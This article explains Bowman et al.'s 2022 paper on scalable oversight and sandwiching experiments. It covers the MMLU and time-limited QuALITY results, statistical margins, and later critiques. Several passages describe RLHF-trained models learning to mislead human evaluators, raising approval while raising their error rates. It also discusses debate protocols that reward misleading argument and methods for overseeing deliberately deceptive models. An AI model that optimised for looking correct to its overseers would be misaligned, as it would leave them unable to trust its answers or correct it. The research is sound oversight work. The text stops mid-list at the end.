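# "Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight" (Bowman et al., 2022): the experiment, its argument and its limits

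## Scalable oversight and the sandwiching design

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems in ways that keep working once those systems outperform their supervisors. Before 2022 researchers mostly wrote about it in the abstract, because nobody had a system that outperformed people broadly enough to practise on. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) proposes a way to study the problem with the models of the time and reports a small first experiment. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, people working with an unreliable chat assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone and higher than they did unaided.

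Anthropic, the AI company where most of the authors worked, published the paper on 4 November 2022. The title page also lists an independent researcher and Surge AI, a data-labelling company whose staff recruited and managed the participants. Samuel Bowman led the project and wrote much of the text. He was an associate professor at New York University, on sabbatical at Anthropic (Potts, 2023, *Podcast episode*).

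### When the supervisor cannot tell

The term "scalable oversight" is older than the paper, and its meaning has shifted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explained it with a robot that cleans an office. The robot's owner is fully able to judge the work by spending a few hours looking over the result, but doesn't have time to do this for every training example. Training therefore relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can meet that test by pushing the mess under the rug. The 2016 paper mostly proposed ways to get more out of a limited number of good judgements, for instance by letting the robot learn which of the easier signals predict the owner's considered verdict.

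Bowman and colleagues instead considered a supervisor of systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". More time may not help that supervisor at all. Writers still use both definitions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes the newer one alongside the older one, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) combines them, describing human supervision as "scarce, limited, or less capable" than the system being supervised.

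The newer sense matters because the usual method of training chat assistants depends heavily on the supervisor's judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to imitate those ratings, then adjust the first model until the second scores it highly. This pushes the model towards truth if the raters can tell true answers from false ones, but towards plausibility if they can judge only how plausible an answer is, and the ratings go up either way. A few months before Bowman's paper, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model might learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed.

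In 2022 this was mostly a prediction. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), which Bowman co-authored, later measured it in models that had not been asked to mislead anyone. A small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers then trained the model with RLHF and repeated the test. When the reward was based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots, people's approval of the model's answers rose by 9.4 percentage points, while its accuracy barely changed. When the reward was based on human judgements on this kind of question, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. On programming problems, where evaluators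 had ten minutes and could run the code, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

Three minutes is a harsh limit for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and the models were small, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to raters who take more time. But the effect was in the direction theory predicted, and a rater without time to check is a reasonable substitute for one without the knowledge to check. Other studies give some idea of the mechanism. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, while unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) became more frequent on one benchmark.

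Raters who make mistakes because they are tired or hurried can be given more time or better pay. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes such mistakes as tractable, but argues that the ways people misjudge a superhuman system are a harder problem because they are very difficult to model. Developers therefore cannot simply correct the ratings for a known bias. Paul Christiano, who invented RLHF while at OpenAI, expressed a similar view in November 2026. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he expected better graders to help only through the next few generations of models.

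### Cotra's proposal

Scalable oversight was hard to study experimentally in 2022. Researchers needed to know whether a model's answers were right to tell whether their method of supervision worked, but if they could judge the answers themselves, they did not have the problem they had set out to study. Bowman and colleagues add that elaborate oversight methods were often cumbersome and unnecessary with the models of the time. Theorists had proposed many methods but tested few. In one of the exceptions, Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write criticisms of summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. But most of the underlying texts were short, and a patient reader could have checked the summaries without help.

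In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way around this problem. For many tasks, some people already know more than the model and others know less. In her design, the people who know less supervise the model, and those who know more take no part until the end, when they evaluate the result. Cotra called this sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Bowman and colleagues described the design as still untested when they took it up.

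Cotra's leading example, which Bowman et al. borrow and label purely illustrative, is medical advice from GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The model has memorised far more medical research than any clinician, but also outdated and debunked research and many uninformed social media posts. Its answer to a patient may draw on any of this. The challenge is for non-clinicians to prompt or train the model until it gives only appropriate advice, without ever involving a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

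The paper suggests that the non-clinicians could begin by putting each question to the model in many different ways and accepting an answer only if the model gives it consistently, on evidence that is also consistent and sounds reasonable. That should weed out haphazard errors. It would do much less against a debunked remedy that thousands of web pages recommend, because the model may recommend it just as consistently, and Bowman and colleagues say plainly that the technique offers no guarantee. By design, the non-clinicians cannot tell which bad answers have slipped through, but the clinicians can, and they catch the errors before any patient acts on them.

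Cotra had other tasks of this kind in mind. People who cannot program would train a model to write code, or people fluent in English or French but not both would train it to translate between them. In each case, the group tries to get the same performance from the model that experts would.

The paper defines the role of each of the three parties fairly precisely. The non-expert participants understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some knowledge or skill they need to do it reliably or to judge whether the model has done it. They have to get reliable work out of the model and have good grounds for believing it is reliable, so finding a sound method is not enough if they can't tell that it is sound.

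The model should have most or all of the knowledge the task needs, yet do significantly worse than experts when tested in a straightforward way. The experts have everything the task needs and judge in good faith, but they take no part in the supervision. Their judgement stands in for the best possible supervision, and the researchers measure the other two parties against it.

### Capable but misaligned

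The design makes sense only if the model contains more knowledge than people can readily get from it. Bowman and colleagues describe this as a contrast between capability and alignment, and define both by the results people get when they try different ways of using the model.

A model is capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention makes it perform well. The intervention might be fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, or few-shot prompting, which places a few worked examples before the question. The idea is that so little instruction could hardly have taught the model the subject, so it must already have had most of the skill. A model is misaligned if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task, without examples or carefully chosen wording.

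"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight" uses "misaligned" in a much weaker sense than is common elsewhere in AI safety, where the word often implies that a system pursues goals of its own. In the paper's sense, a model can be misaligned regardless of its motives. A model that deliberately withheld sound medical advice would count as misaligned, and so would a model that knew the sound advice but answered like a careless forum post because its training data contained many such posts.

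In his interview with Potts, Bowman drew the same contrast between two parts of developing a model. One part teaches the model how language and the world work, and the other teaches it what its developers want. His example was BERT, an older language model, which learns English in its first round of training and the meaning of a particular test's labels in its second. Potts objected that this describes what everyone in the field does all day, and that "alignment" was a confusing name for it. Bowman replied that the word becomes useful when people think about future systems, because one can imagine a system that is able to do what its users want and still doesn't do it.

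Potts's valid point also applies to the paper's definition. "Small-to-moderate" has no number attached, and the difference between drawing knowledge out of a model and putting it in is a matter of degree. The definition also has a practical drawback. Showing that a model is capable requires good examples of the task done correctly. Only people who know the answers can supply these, and such people exist in a sandwiching experiment.

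### Two loops

Bowman and colleagues organise the research as one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model, look at what it does, change their approach and try again. They have no outside signal for when to stop, so they continue until they are convinced that the model is aligned and performs well enough. The experts examine the model only after that, in the outer loop, and compare it with one they have aligned under their own careful supervision.

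In the outer loop, the researchers use what the experts found to revise the method of supervision, then run the inner loop again. For example, the non-clinicians might rely on the consistency test and declare themselves satisfied, then learn from the clinicians that the model still recommends a discredited treatment. The researchers might next have the group ask for the best case against every piece of advice before accepting it. After enough rounds, the researchers should learn whether any strategy of this type is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often such strategies fail and how much harm the failures are likely to do.

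The inner loop ends when the non-experts decide they have finished, so the most informative failure is a group that is confident but wrong. Sandwiching reveals their mistaken belief that the task was complete, as well as the wrong answers that an ordinary accuracy test would record. That mistaken belief is the error that would matter with a system that no one can check.

Bowman and colleagues ultimately want to do without the outer loop, using techniques that let people carry out the inner loop confidently and correctly "on the first attempt", with no expert feedback, across a wide range of tasks and with increasingly capable models. Breadth is essential because if researchers revise a method ten times against the same clinicians' verdicts, it may owe much of its success to that feedback. If the method then works the first time it is tried on contract law, with people who know no law, that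 is better evidence that it works without expert help.

The sandwiching design does not prescribe a method of supervision. The simplest method is conversation with the model. The paper also lists debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question before a human judge, and market-making, in which a single model keeps producing whatever argument would most change the judge's mind. In other methods, a second model helps people criticise the first. Debate and market-making sometimes reward a model for arguing misleadingly. Bowman and colleagues consider this an advantage for sandwiching, because participants then have to resist realistic misleading arguments even when the model is otherwise well-behaved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports progress with such methods in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI company using them in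 production.

### Two relaxations

The full design is resource-intensive because it needs non-experts who can retrain a large model, and experts who judge it only at the end, for as many rounds as the outer loop takes. For their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways and accepted narrower conclusions as a result.

Bowman et al. first held the model fixed. Participants could talk to it as much as they liked, but they could not inspect its workings or train it further. In Cotra's version, success means that the non-experts end up with a model that does the task well on its own, whereas here they need only reach the right answers themselves, by questioning the model and weighing its replies. The experiment therefore tests the human-model team. The paper suggests that developers could later train the model on such teams' answers if they collected enough of them,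 but the experiment does not attempt this.

The other change removed the experts. If the task consists of multiple-choice questions from an existing dataset, researchers can score participants against its answer key instead. But they can no longer compare participants' results with the best performance an expert could have obtained from the same model. Bowman and colleagues recommended starting with both changes and dropping them as it became clearer which techniques showed promise.

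## The experiment on MMLU and time-limited QuALITY

With the model fixed and an answer key in place of the experts, Bowman and colleagues still needed tasks suited to sandwiching. Careful people had to do badly on these tasks alone but much better with the model's help. They chose two existing sets of four-option multiple-choice questions: MMLU, for which participants lack the knowledge, and QuALITY, for which they lack the time.

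### Exam questions and long stories

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains 15,908 questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered them from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). Few people know the answers across so many fields, but the training data of a model trained on much of the internet includes a lot of the relevant material. Bowman and colleagues expected the model to be poor at combining this material, so the participants could still contribute.

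Hendrycks and colleagues had already tested people on MMLU, which Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to do. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%, where guessing gives 25%. The 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave for experts is an estimate that combines 95th-percentile scores on real exams with educated guesses for subjects that had no such scores. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of the questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer marked as correct or two options that are both right, so a random sample of 100 would include six or seven flawed questions on average.

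QuALITY tests reading comprehension. Its passages are mostly old science fiction stories, along with articles from the magazine *Slate* and other non-fiction. Bowman and colleagues put their length at about 5,000 words. To build the dataset, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers to read each passage in full and then write questions that people could not answer by skimming. To check the difficulty, they gave the questions to other people who had only 45 seconds with the text, and who got 48.2% right.

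Bowman and his colleagues gave participants five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, while the model received the whole passage at once. Anyone fluent in English with a college education should be able to answer the questions given enough time, so "expert" means something different here than on MMLU. The expert score of 93.5% comes from Pang and colleagues, who had three crowdworkers answer each of 367 questions with no time limit and took the majority answer.

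### How the experiment ran

The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful in conversation. Ten people took part, five for each dataset, and Surge AI paid them at least $20 an hour with no bonus for correct answers. Each participant answered 100 randomly chosen questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it or any other outside help. Since the assisted questions came first, any skill participants gained from practice would have raised their unassisted scores and made the assistant look less useful.

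Participants saw a chat window beside the question. On MMLU the window started empty, and on both tasks the model received the question and options only if the participant typed them in. Participants could ask whatever they liked. A reset button removed the conversation from the model's input but left it on the participant's screen. Participants read in the instructions that resetting might help because the assistant was very unlikely to contradict itself, so one early mistake could shape everything that followed. They also read that simply asking the assistant for the answers would get fewer than three quarters right, and that the researchers wanted to see whether participants could reach 80% or 90%.

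For each question, participants chose an answer and one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. The interface then showed them the correct answer. This feedback departs from the sandwiching design, but Bowman and colleagues wanted participants to see which tactics worked and to keep trying new ones. Any learning was slight, with accuracy rising by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Three of the eight participants in the analysis did not improve.

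The researchers also tested the model without a human partner on each dataset's full validation set, the part developers use for trial runs (1,540 questions in MMLU). In the simplest condition, they gave the model each question and took the answer it rated most likely. In the 5-shot condition, they put five example questions with correct answers before each question. In the best-of-20 condition, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model trained on human preferences picked the best attempt, and the first model used that attempt to answer. On MMLU, this condition also included the five examples, but QuALITY's passages were too long to leave room for any.

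### The scores

| Condition | MMLU accuracy (%) | QuALITY accuracy (%) | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2 | 48.6 | 6 | 17 |
| Participants alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 | 10 | 15 |
| Model, simply asked | 57.2 | 59.2 | 6 | 7 |
| Model, 5-shot | 61.9 | – | 4 | – |
| Model, best-of-20 reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 | 16 | 17 |
| Participant with model | 75.4 | 76.8 | 12 | 7 |
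| Participants with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 | 18 | 11 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 | – | – |

Participants who used the assistant scored about ten points higher than the best model-only condition on both tasks. They also beat their own unassisted scores, by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. All eight participants in the analysis scored above 71% with the assistant, so none did worse than the model at its best. Bowman and colleagues take this as prima facie evidence that the model was misaligned in the paper's sense, because people got more out of it by working with it than by simply asking it for answers. On MMLU, though, participants must have got some answers right from what they already knew.

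Sandwiching needs a model that outperforms unassisted participants, and MMLU barely met that condition. The average participant alone and the model when simply asked both scored 57.2%. The model pulled ahead only with worked examples and reasoning, and the examples came from the answer key. Even then, its score of 65.6% was about level with the 66.0% from a vote among four unassisted people. The gap was clearer on QuALITY, where the model scored ten points above the average participant before any special prompting.

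MMLU no longer works for sandwiching experiments, which need human experts who outperform the model. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI's o1 model scored 91.8% in late 2024, above the estimate for human experts.

Calibration error measures how well people and models judge the reliability of their answers. The researchers sorted answers into five groups by stated confidence, compared each group's confidence with its accuracy, and averaged the gaps. For example, a group with 42% confidence and 39% accuracy has an error of 3 points.

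The assistant made calibration worse on MMLU and better on QuALITY. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so participants went from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident. On QuALITY, confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to the actual accuracy of 77%. Participants on that task could check claims against the text, which may explain the difference.

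### Combining four answers

The weighted vote combines four participants' answers to the same question and gives confident people more influence. Each participant's stated confidence is treated as the probability of the option they chose, and the remaining probability is split equally among the other three options. The researchers multiply the four participants' probabilities for each option and choose the one with the highest product.

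Suppose one participant chooses B with 80% confidence, two choose C with 42%, and the fourth picks A as a 25% guess. The first participant's remaining 20% gives C a probability of 6.7%, and each of the C voters gives B 19.3%. The fourth has spread 25% over every option and so has no influence. The two leading products are:

- B: 0.80 × 0.193 × 0.193 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0075
- C: 0.067 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0029

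B wins, although twice as many people chose C.

Multiplying people's probabilities also turns moderate agreement into near-certainty. If four people all choose B with 60% confidence and the products are scaled to add up to 100%, B ends up with 99%. That would be reasonable if the four had independent evidence, but in the assisted condition they had all consulted the same model.

With the assistant, 84 of the 100 votes on MMLU and 89 of the 100 on QuALITY had the maximum confidence of 99%. Of these, 81% were correct on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY, which left about 16 wrong answers on MMLU and 11 on QuALITY. Accuracy across all votes was only slightly lower, at 78% and 86%, so maximum confidence was a poor guide to which answers to trust.

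On MMLU, voting raised unassisted participants' accuracy by nearly nine points but assisted participants' accuracy by fewer than three. A likely reason is that unassisted people know different things, while people who rely on the same model share its mistakes. On QuALITY, voting helped assisted participants more, adding nine points to their accuracy but little to that of unassisted participants, many of whose answers were close to guesses.

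### The two people left out

The human scores in the table come from four participants per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each who probably did not count as a non-expert. Without the assistant, one of the two excluded people scored 84% on MMLU and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, far above the rest. Each of them, working alone, beat the combined vote of the other four, who had the model's help. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

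The paper gives no averages for all five participants, but simple arithmetic supplies them for the unassisted condition:

- MMLU: (4 × 57.2 + 84) / 5 ≈ 62.6%
- QuALITY: (4 × 48.6 + 89) / 5 ≈ 56.7%

On MMLU, the unassisted average for all five people is higher than the model's score, whether the model is simply asked the question or first given five examples. On QuALITY, the average is less than three points below the model's score. The assisted averages can't be corrected in the same way, because the paper reports only unassisted scores for the two people it excluded.

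### How much 100 questions can show

A different random sample of 100 questions would have given somewhat different scores. The paper's results table has no error bars, so the margins below are calculated from the published scores.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent questions as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Assisted participants scored 75.4% on 100 MMLU questions, so the standard error is 4.3 points and the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. The average comes from 400 answers, four per question, which would halve the margin if they were all independent. But people tend to find the same questions hard, and Miller warns against treating several answers to one question as independent, so the true margin is somewhere between 4 and 8 points.

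For the difference between two separate samples, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. On the cautious assumption that the four participants' answers count as one, the comparisons come out as follows:

| Comparison | MMLU difference (points) | QuALITY difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant with model vs participant alone | 18 ± 13 | 28 ± 13 |
| Participant with model vs best model condition | 10 ± 9 | 10 ± 9 |
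| Vote with model vs vote without | 12 ± 12 | 36 ± 12 |

The assistant almost certainly helped individual participants on both tasks. Their lead over the model alone is probably real, but it could be as small as a point or two. The weakest result is the gain in the MMLU vote, which is no larger than its margin of error. These margins account for the choice of questions but not the choice of participants, which also matters with four people per task.

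### How participants questioned the assistant

Conversations on MMLU averaged 10.9 turns and two resets. On QuALITY they averaged 6.3 turns and hardly any resets, probably because of the time limit. Bowman and colleagues describe participants' tactics using the transcripts and several pages of notes per person, but they did not measure how much each tactic contributed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Confirmation bias*, that longer conversations on MMLU more often ended in a wrong answer.

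Participants on MMLU learned to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They found it useful to ask for facts and definitions before mentioning the question. One wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

A dialogue about property law shows how this worked. A farmer had sold land on the condition that later owners divide it only into lots of at least two acres, for single-family homes, and the participant had to choose which of four options this condition was an example of. The participant first described the case without listing the options, and the assistant called the condition a restrictive covenant, which was not one of them. The participant then reset the assistant, asked it to define three of the options, and asked which of them would cover a limit on lot size. The assistant chose "negative covenant".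 The participant reset it again, pasted in the whole case with all four options, and got the same answer, which was correct.

Another common tactic was to turn each option into a separate true-or-false question, reset after each one, and look for contradictions. Participants also asked the assistant to work through problems step by step and corrected any errors they noticed. The assistant accepted corrections readily, sometimes even when the participant was the one who had misunderstood.

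On QuALITY, people mostly used the assistant to find the right part of the story. They asked for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the text to check that it was real. Even when the assistant paraphrased, it often included a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that led to the right passage. It was less helpful with questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where participants saw it invent details.

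Participants sometimes reached the right answer even when the assistant's replies were quite poor. In one dialogue, the assistant said that a space patrol captain's night out had let a pirate escape, and supported this with a quotation that did not mention the pirate. When the participant asked whether anyone mugged the captain, it said yes and described a space battle. The participant then asked about the other details in the answer options one by one and chose correctly.

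### A wrong answer that survived three conversations

Bowman and colleagues also include a dialogue in which the same tactics failed. The question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his colleagues Ronald Lippitt and Ralph White. The options were laissez-faire, democratic, authoritarian, or a mix of laissez-faire and democratic.

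The participant first asked a general question about the experiment. The assistant described preschool children playing with blocks and said that those in the democratic setting were more cooperative and more satisfied. In a new conversation, the participant asked whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work. The assistant said no, and that the democratic group had been the most productive and the laissez-faire group the least. In a third conversation, the participant asked the same about authoritarian leadership. The assistant again said no, but this time it said that a "participative" style had produced the most work and that authoritarian leadership was the least effective. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

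The answer key is right in this case. *Leadership Styles*, a Florida International University summary of White and Lippitt's own account, reports that groups of ten-year-old boys did more work under autocratic leaders but showed more originality and stronger motivation under democratic ones. The assistant also got the children's age group wrong.

The participant had asked an open question, restarted the conversation twice and tested two of the options separately. There were warning signs, since the assistant had named two different styles as the least productive and had listed "participative" leadership as separate from democratic leadership. But it rejected the correct answer in both conversations about output. Restarting removes mistakes that the model repeats only to stay consistent with itself, but mistakes from training can recur in every new conversation, and a participant who had never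 heard of the experiment had no other way to check.

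## Whether tasks with answer keys can measure progress

The researchers could tell that the Lewin dialogue ended in a wrong answer because they had an answer key. Nobody will have a key for the questions that scalable oversight is ultimately about, so the value of the design depends on an inference from tasks with known answers to tasks without them. Bowman and colleagues never set this inference out in steps. Reconstructed from their paper, it runs roughly like this:

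1. A good oversight method lets non-experts get right answers from a model they cannot trust.
2. Researchers can tell whether the non-experts succeeded by checking their answers against a key the non-experts have not seen.
3. The non-experts are in roughly the position that everyone will be in towards a model that surpasses all experts.
4. So a method that succeeds on the first attempt, on many tasks and with ever stronger models, will probably also work where no key exists.

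Bowman and colleagues conclude only that success would suggest the techniques are likely to be up to the job "at least in some important ways". They also give six reasons why their results do not justify relying on plain conversation to oversee more capable models. A larger experiment could address some of these reasons, but others count against the inference itself.

### Right answers without oversight

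Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that how often users end up with the right answer is the wrong measure of an oversight method. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who followed OpenTrust would be right just as often without overseeing anything.

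Participants who blindly trusted the assistant would have scored badly in 2022, when it answered fewer than 60% of the questions correctly if asked directly. But as models improve and oversight becomes more important, people who simply defer to the model will score higher, so accuracy becomes a worse measure of oversight.

Bowman noticed a version of this problem in July 2022, while considering whether a weaker model could stand in for the non-expert to speed up experiments. If the two models differ only in capability, the weaker one should ask the stronger one to do the task. He also warned that many apparent alignment failures in the models of the time would largely be gaps in capability. The MMLU transcripts partly support this warning. When a participant corrected the assistant's arithmetic, the team's score improved because the person supplied a skill the model lacked, not because they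 drew out knowledge it already had. Part of the team's ten-point lead over the model is therefore not evidence of misalignment in the paper's sense, though nobody has measured how large that part is.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a different measure, the agent score difference. Researchers have the model argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another, and each time record the probability the judge gives the answer being argued for. If the judge gives the true answer 0.8 in the first run and the false answer 0.6 in the second, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. OpenTrust rewards lies as much as truth, so both probabilities are 1 and the score is zero, as it should be.

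Researchers still need an answer key to know which run was truthful. The measure also assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves much like a misaligned model. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and also that methods that do well in such tests may work only in domains where the truth is available.

Accuracy can also mislead by hiding how much of a model's knowledge a method failed to draw out. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that their participants obtained only what the assistant would say when asked directly. Extra incentives, or interpretability tools that examine a model's internal workings, might have drawn out much more. Without live experts to compare against, nobody knows how close 78% on MMLU was to the limit of what the model's knowledge would allow. Bowman and colleagues reply that incremental progress in the relaxed setting is still progress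 on the general problem. This is fair when researchers compare two methods on the same model, because they can see which does better without knowing the limit.

### The answer key

Bowman and colleagues count their decision to reveal the answers as a limitation, because it removed one of the main difficulties of oversight, recognising when a method has become reliable enough to use. They argue that the questions were too varied for the answers to teach anyone reusable facts, and accuracy barely rose. That addresses the worry that participants learned the material. But each participant worked through 100 questions without having to decide that a method was ready and then find out whether it was. For later studies, Bowman and colleagues planned to let people practise on a different task.

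Bowman et al. also say that their results are too weak for high-stakes use, because participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims and felt sure of them. This counts against conversation as a method of oversight but in favor of the experimental design, which is meant to expose such errors.

A bigger problem with answer keys is that the people who write them can be wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent model errors on six physics tests. The model was wrong in 19 cases. In 194, the question or the reference answer was at fault. In the other 95, the grading software had rejected a correct answer, often because the model had written it in a different algebraic form.

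Multiple choice avoids the grading problem, but there are still about ten faulty questions for every real error. The tests as a whole are better than this ratio suggests, because for four of the six the physicists looked only at questions the model seemed to have failed on every attempt. Those questions are important in a sandwiching experiment, though, because they are the ones on which a participant should apparently overrule the model. If the question is faulty, a participant who sensibly sides with the model loses marks. Finding the faults takes experts, so replacing experts with an answer key saves less as the questions get harder.

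### A model that does not change

Bowman and colleagues argue that success with a fixed model is evidence "nearly as strong" as success in the full design. They say that if people can reliably and confidently get what they want from a model by talking to it, this is a valuable solution for some purposes, at least for that task and level of capability.

The claim seems right when the team's answer is the end product, as when someone questions a model about a single legal case. It seems too generous when the answers are used to train the model. Imitating the team's answers would copy its mistakes, and rewarding the model for the team's approval could be worse, because the model would adapt to whatever the team fails to notice. Wen and colleagues found this effect when RLHF raised evaluators' error rates. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*,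 also expect that if developers optimise AI-written safety research for human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A fixed model does not adapt in this way to the people questioning it. The "nearly as strong" claim also applies only when the team succeeds reliably, which the 2022 participants did not.

### How closely the participants' position resembles ours

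Someone short of time can still check any single claim on QuALITY, because they can understand the right paragraph once they find it. Finding the right textbook page might not be enough on MMLU, because someone who has never studied property law might still not know whether it applies to the question.

Experiments on debate suggest that this difference matters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as judges. Debate helped judges who could not see the text a question was about, but it gave weaker judges little or no advantage when they had the same information as the debaters. Hiding the text restricts a supervisor more than a time limit does, since Bowman's participants could search theirs, but in both cases the supervisor mainly lacks access to the text. Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap between people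 and superhuman systems will probably extend to reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and that experiments should reflect this. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accordingly recruited people without expertise in the subjects under debate instead of withholding a text.

Timed QuALITY is therefore a reasonable model of the older oversight problem, in which the robot's owner could judge the cleaning but doesn't have the time. MMLU is closer to the problem that Bowman and colleagues set out to study, but their more convincing results came from QuALITY.

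Excluding the two participants also makes it harder to observe cases in which the assistant fails to help. This selection effect was partly avoidable, although Bowman and colleagues call it "real but unavoidable". With a qualifying test and a cut-off fixed in advance, the researchers would at least not have had to decide whom to drop after seeing the scores.

The task was also unusually familiar to the model. Multiple-choice questions are fairly common on the web, so to some extent the model already had supervised training on them. Bowman and colleagues expect oversight to matter most when people ask a model for something substantially different from what it learned to do.

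Nobody set up the 2022 assistant to mislead its users, though the paper's wider aim includes overseeing models that do so intentionally. One idea for making experiments more realistic was to let a weak chess program learn from a strong one that sometimes recommends a subtly losing move. Bowman was unsure whether learning from such unreliable advice was a problem specific to alignment.

Early critics of sandwiching thought it left out disputes about values. Clinicians can judge whether the non-clinicians succeeded because people broadly agree on what makes medical advice good, but no group of experts can settle what an AI system ought to value. The critics still thought sandwiching was worthwhile, because it would require researchers to get better at interpreting human feedback and at getting the behaviour they want from large models.

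Multiple choice also avoids much of the difficulty of open-ended work, because a participant choosing between four options never has to explain to the model what a good answer would look like. Someone who wants an essay or a research plan must explain this, and the model may misunderstand. Bowman and colleagues concede that unambiguous multiple-choice questions are a controlled and relatively unrealistic setting.

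### Oversight or general capability

When scores on these tasks rise, researchers need to know whether oversight has improved or only the models have. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether benchmarks that people associate with AI safety measure anything distinct from general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by combining its scores on 12 standard tests, weighted so that the combined scores differed most between models. They then compared how the models ranked on capability and on each safety benchmark.

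The correlation with general capability was 88.8% for QuALITY and 77.7% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions popular in oversight research. MMLU was one of the 12 tests used to define capability. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They conclude that many methods developed for scalable oversight tend to be repackaged ways of improving general capability.

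This conclusion goes further than the correlations support. Ren and colleagues ranked models working alone, whereas Bowman and colleagues compared people using a model with the same model by itself. A stronger model raises both scores, but the difference between them can still reflect the method. Ren and colleagues accept similar reasoning elsewhere in their paper. They say the Brier score, which mixes accuracy with calibration, may be suitable for comparing calibration techniques on one model but is highly misleading across models.

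They reply that researchers rarely keep to such rules. In early work on whether image classifiers can cope with corrupted pictures, researchers proposed measures that controlled for general capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. If a benchmark becomes popular, the easiest way to raise the score is to use a better model. This warning applies directly to testing oversight with ever stronger models. A rise in team scores across model generations would be little evidence of better oversight unless researchers also reported what each model scored alone.

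In a discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a reader objected that the correlations could reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmarks, since newer models may have had more safety work as well as more capability. Adamk agreed that the correlations do not establish an intrinsic or causal connection, but defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

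*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports how closely MMLU scores correlate with performance on R-Judge, a benchmark for spotting unsafe behaviour by AI agents. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.71 for one measure of R-Judge performance but only 0.16 for another. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the sample contained nine models. With samples this small, a correlation can depend heavily on which measure and which models the researchers choose.

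### From the proxy to the real task

Even a method that does well for the right reasons on MMLU has to carry over to questions nobody can mark. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a closely related problem. They ask when developers can train a model on an easily checked proxy and expect it to do well at the real task. For example, a model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will become good at designing new ones. They name three conditions:

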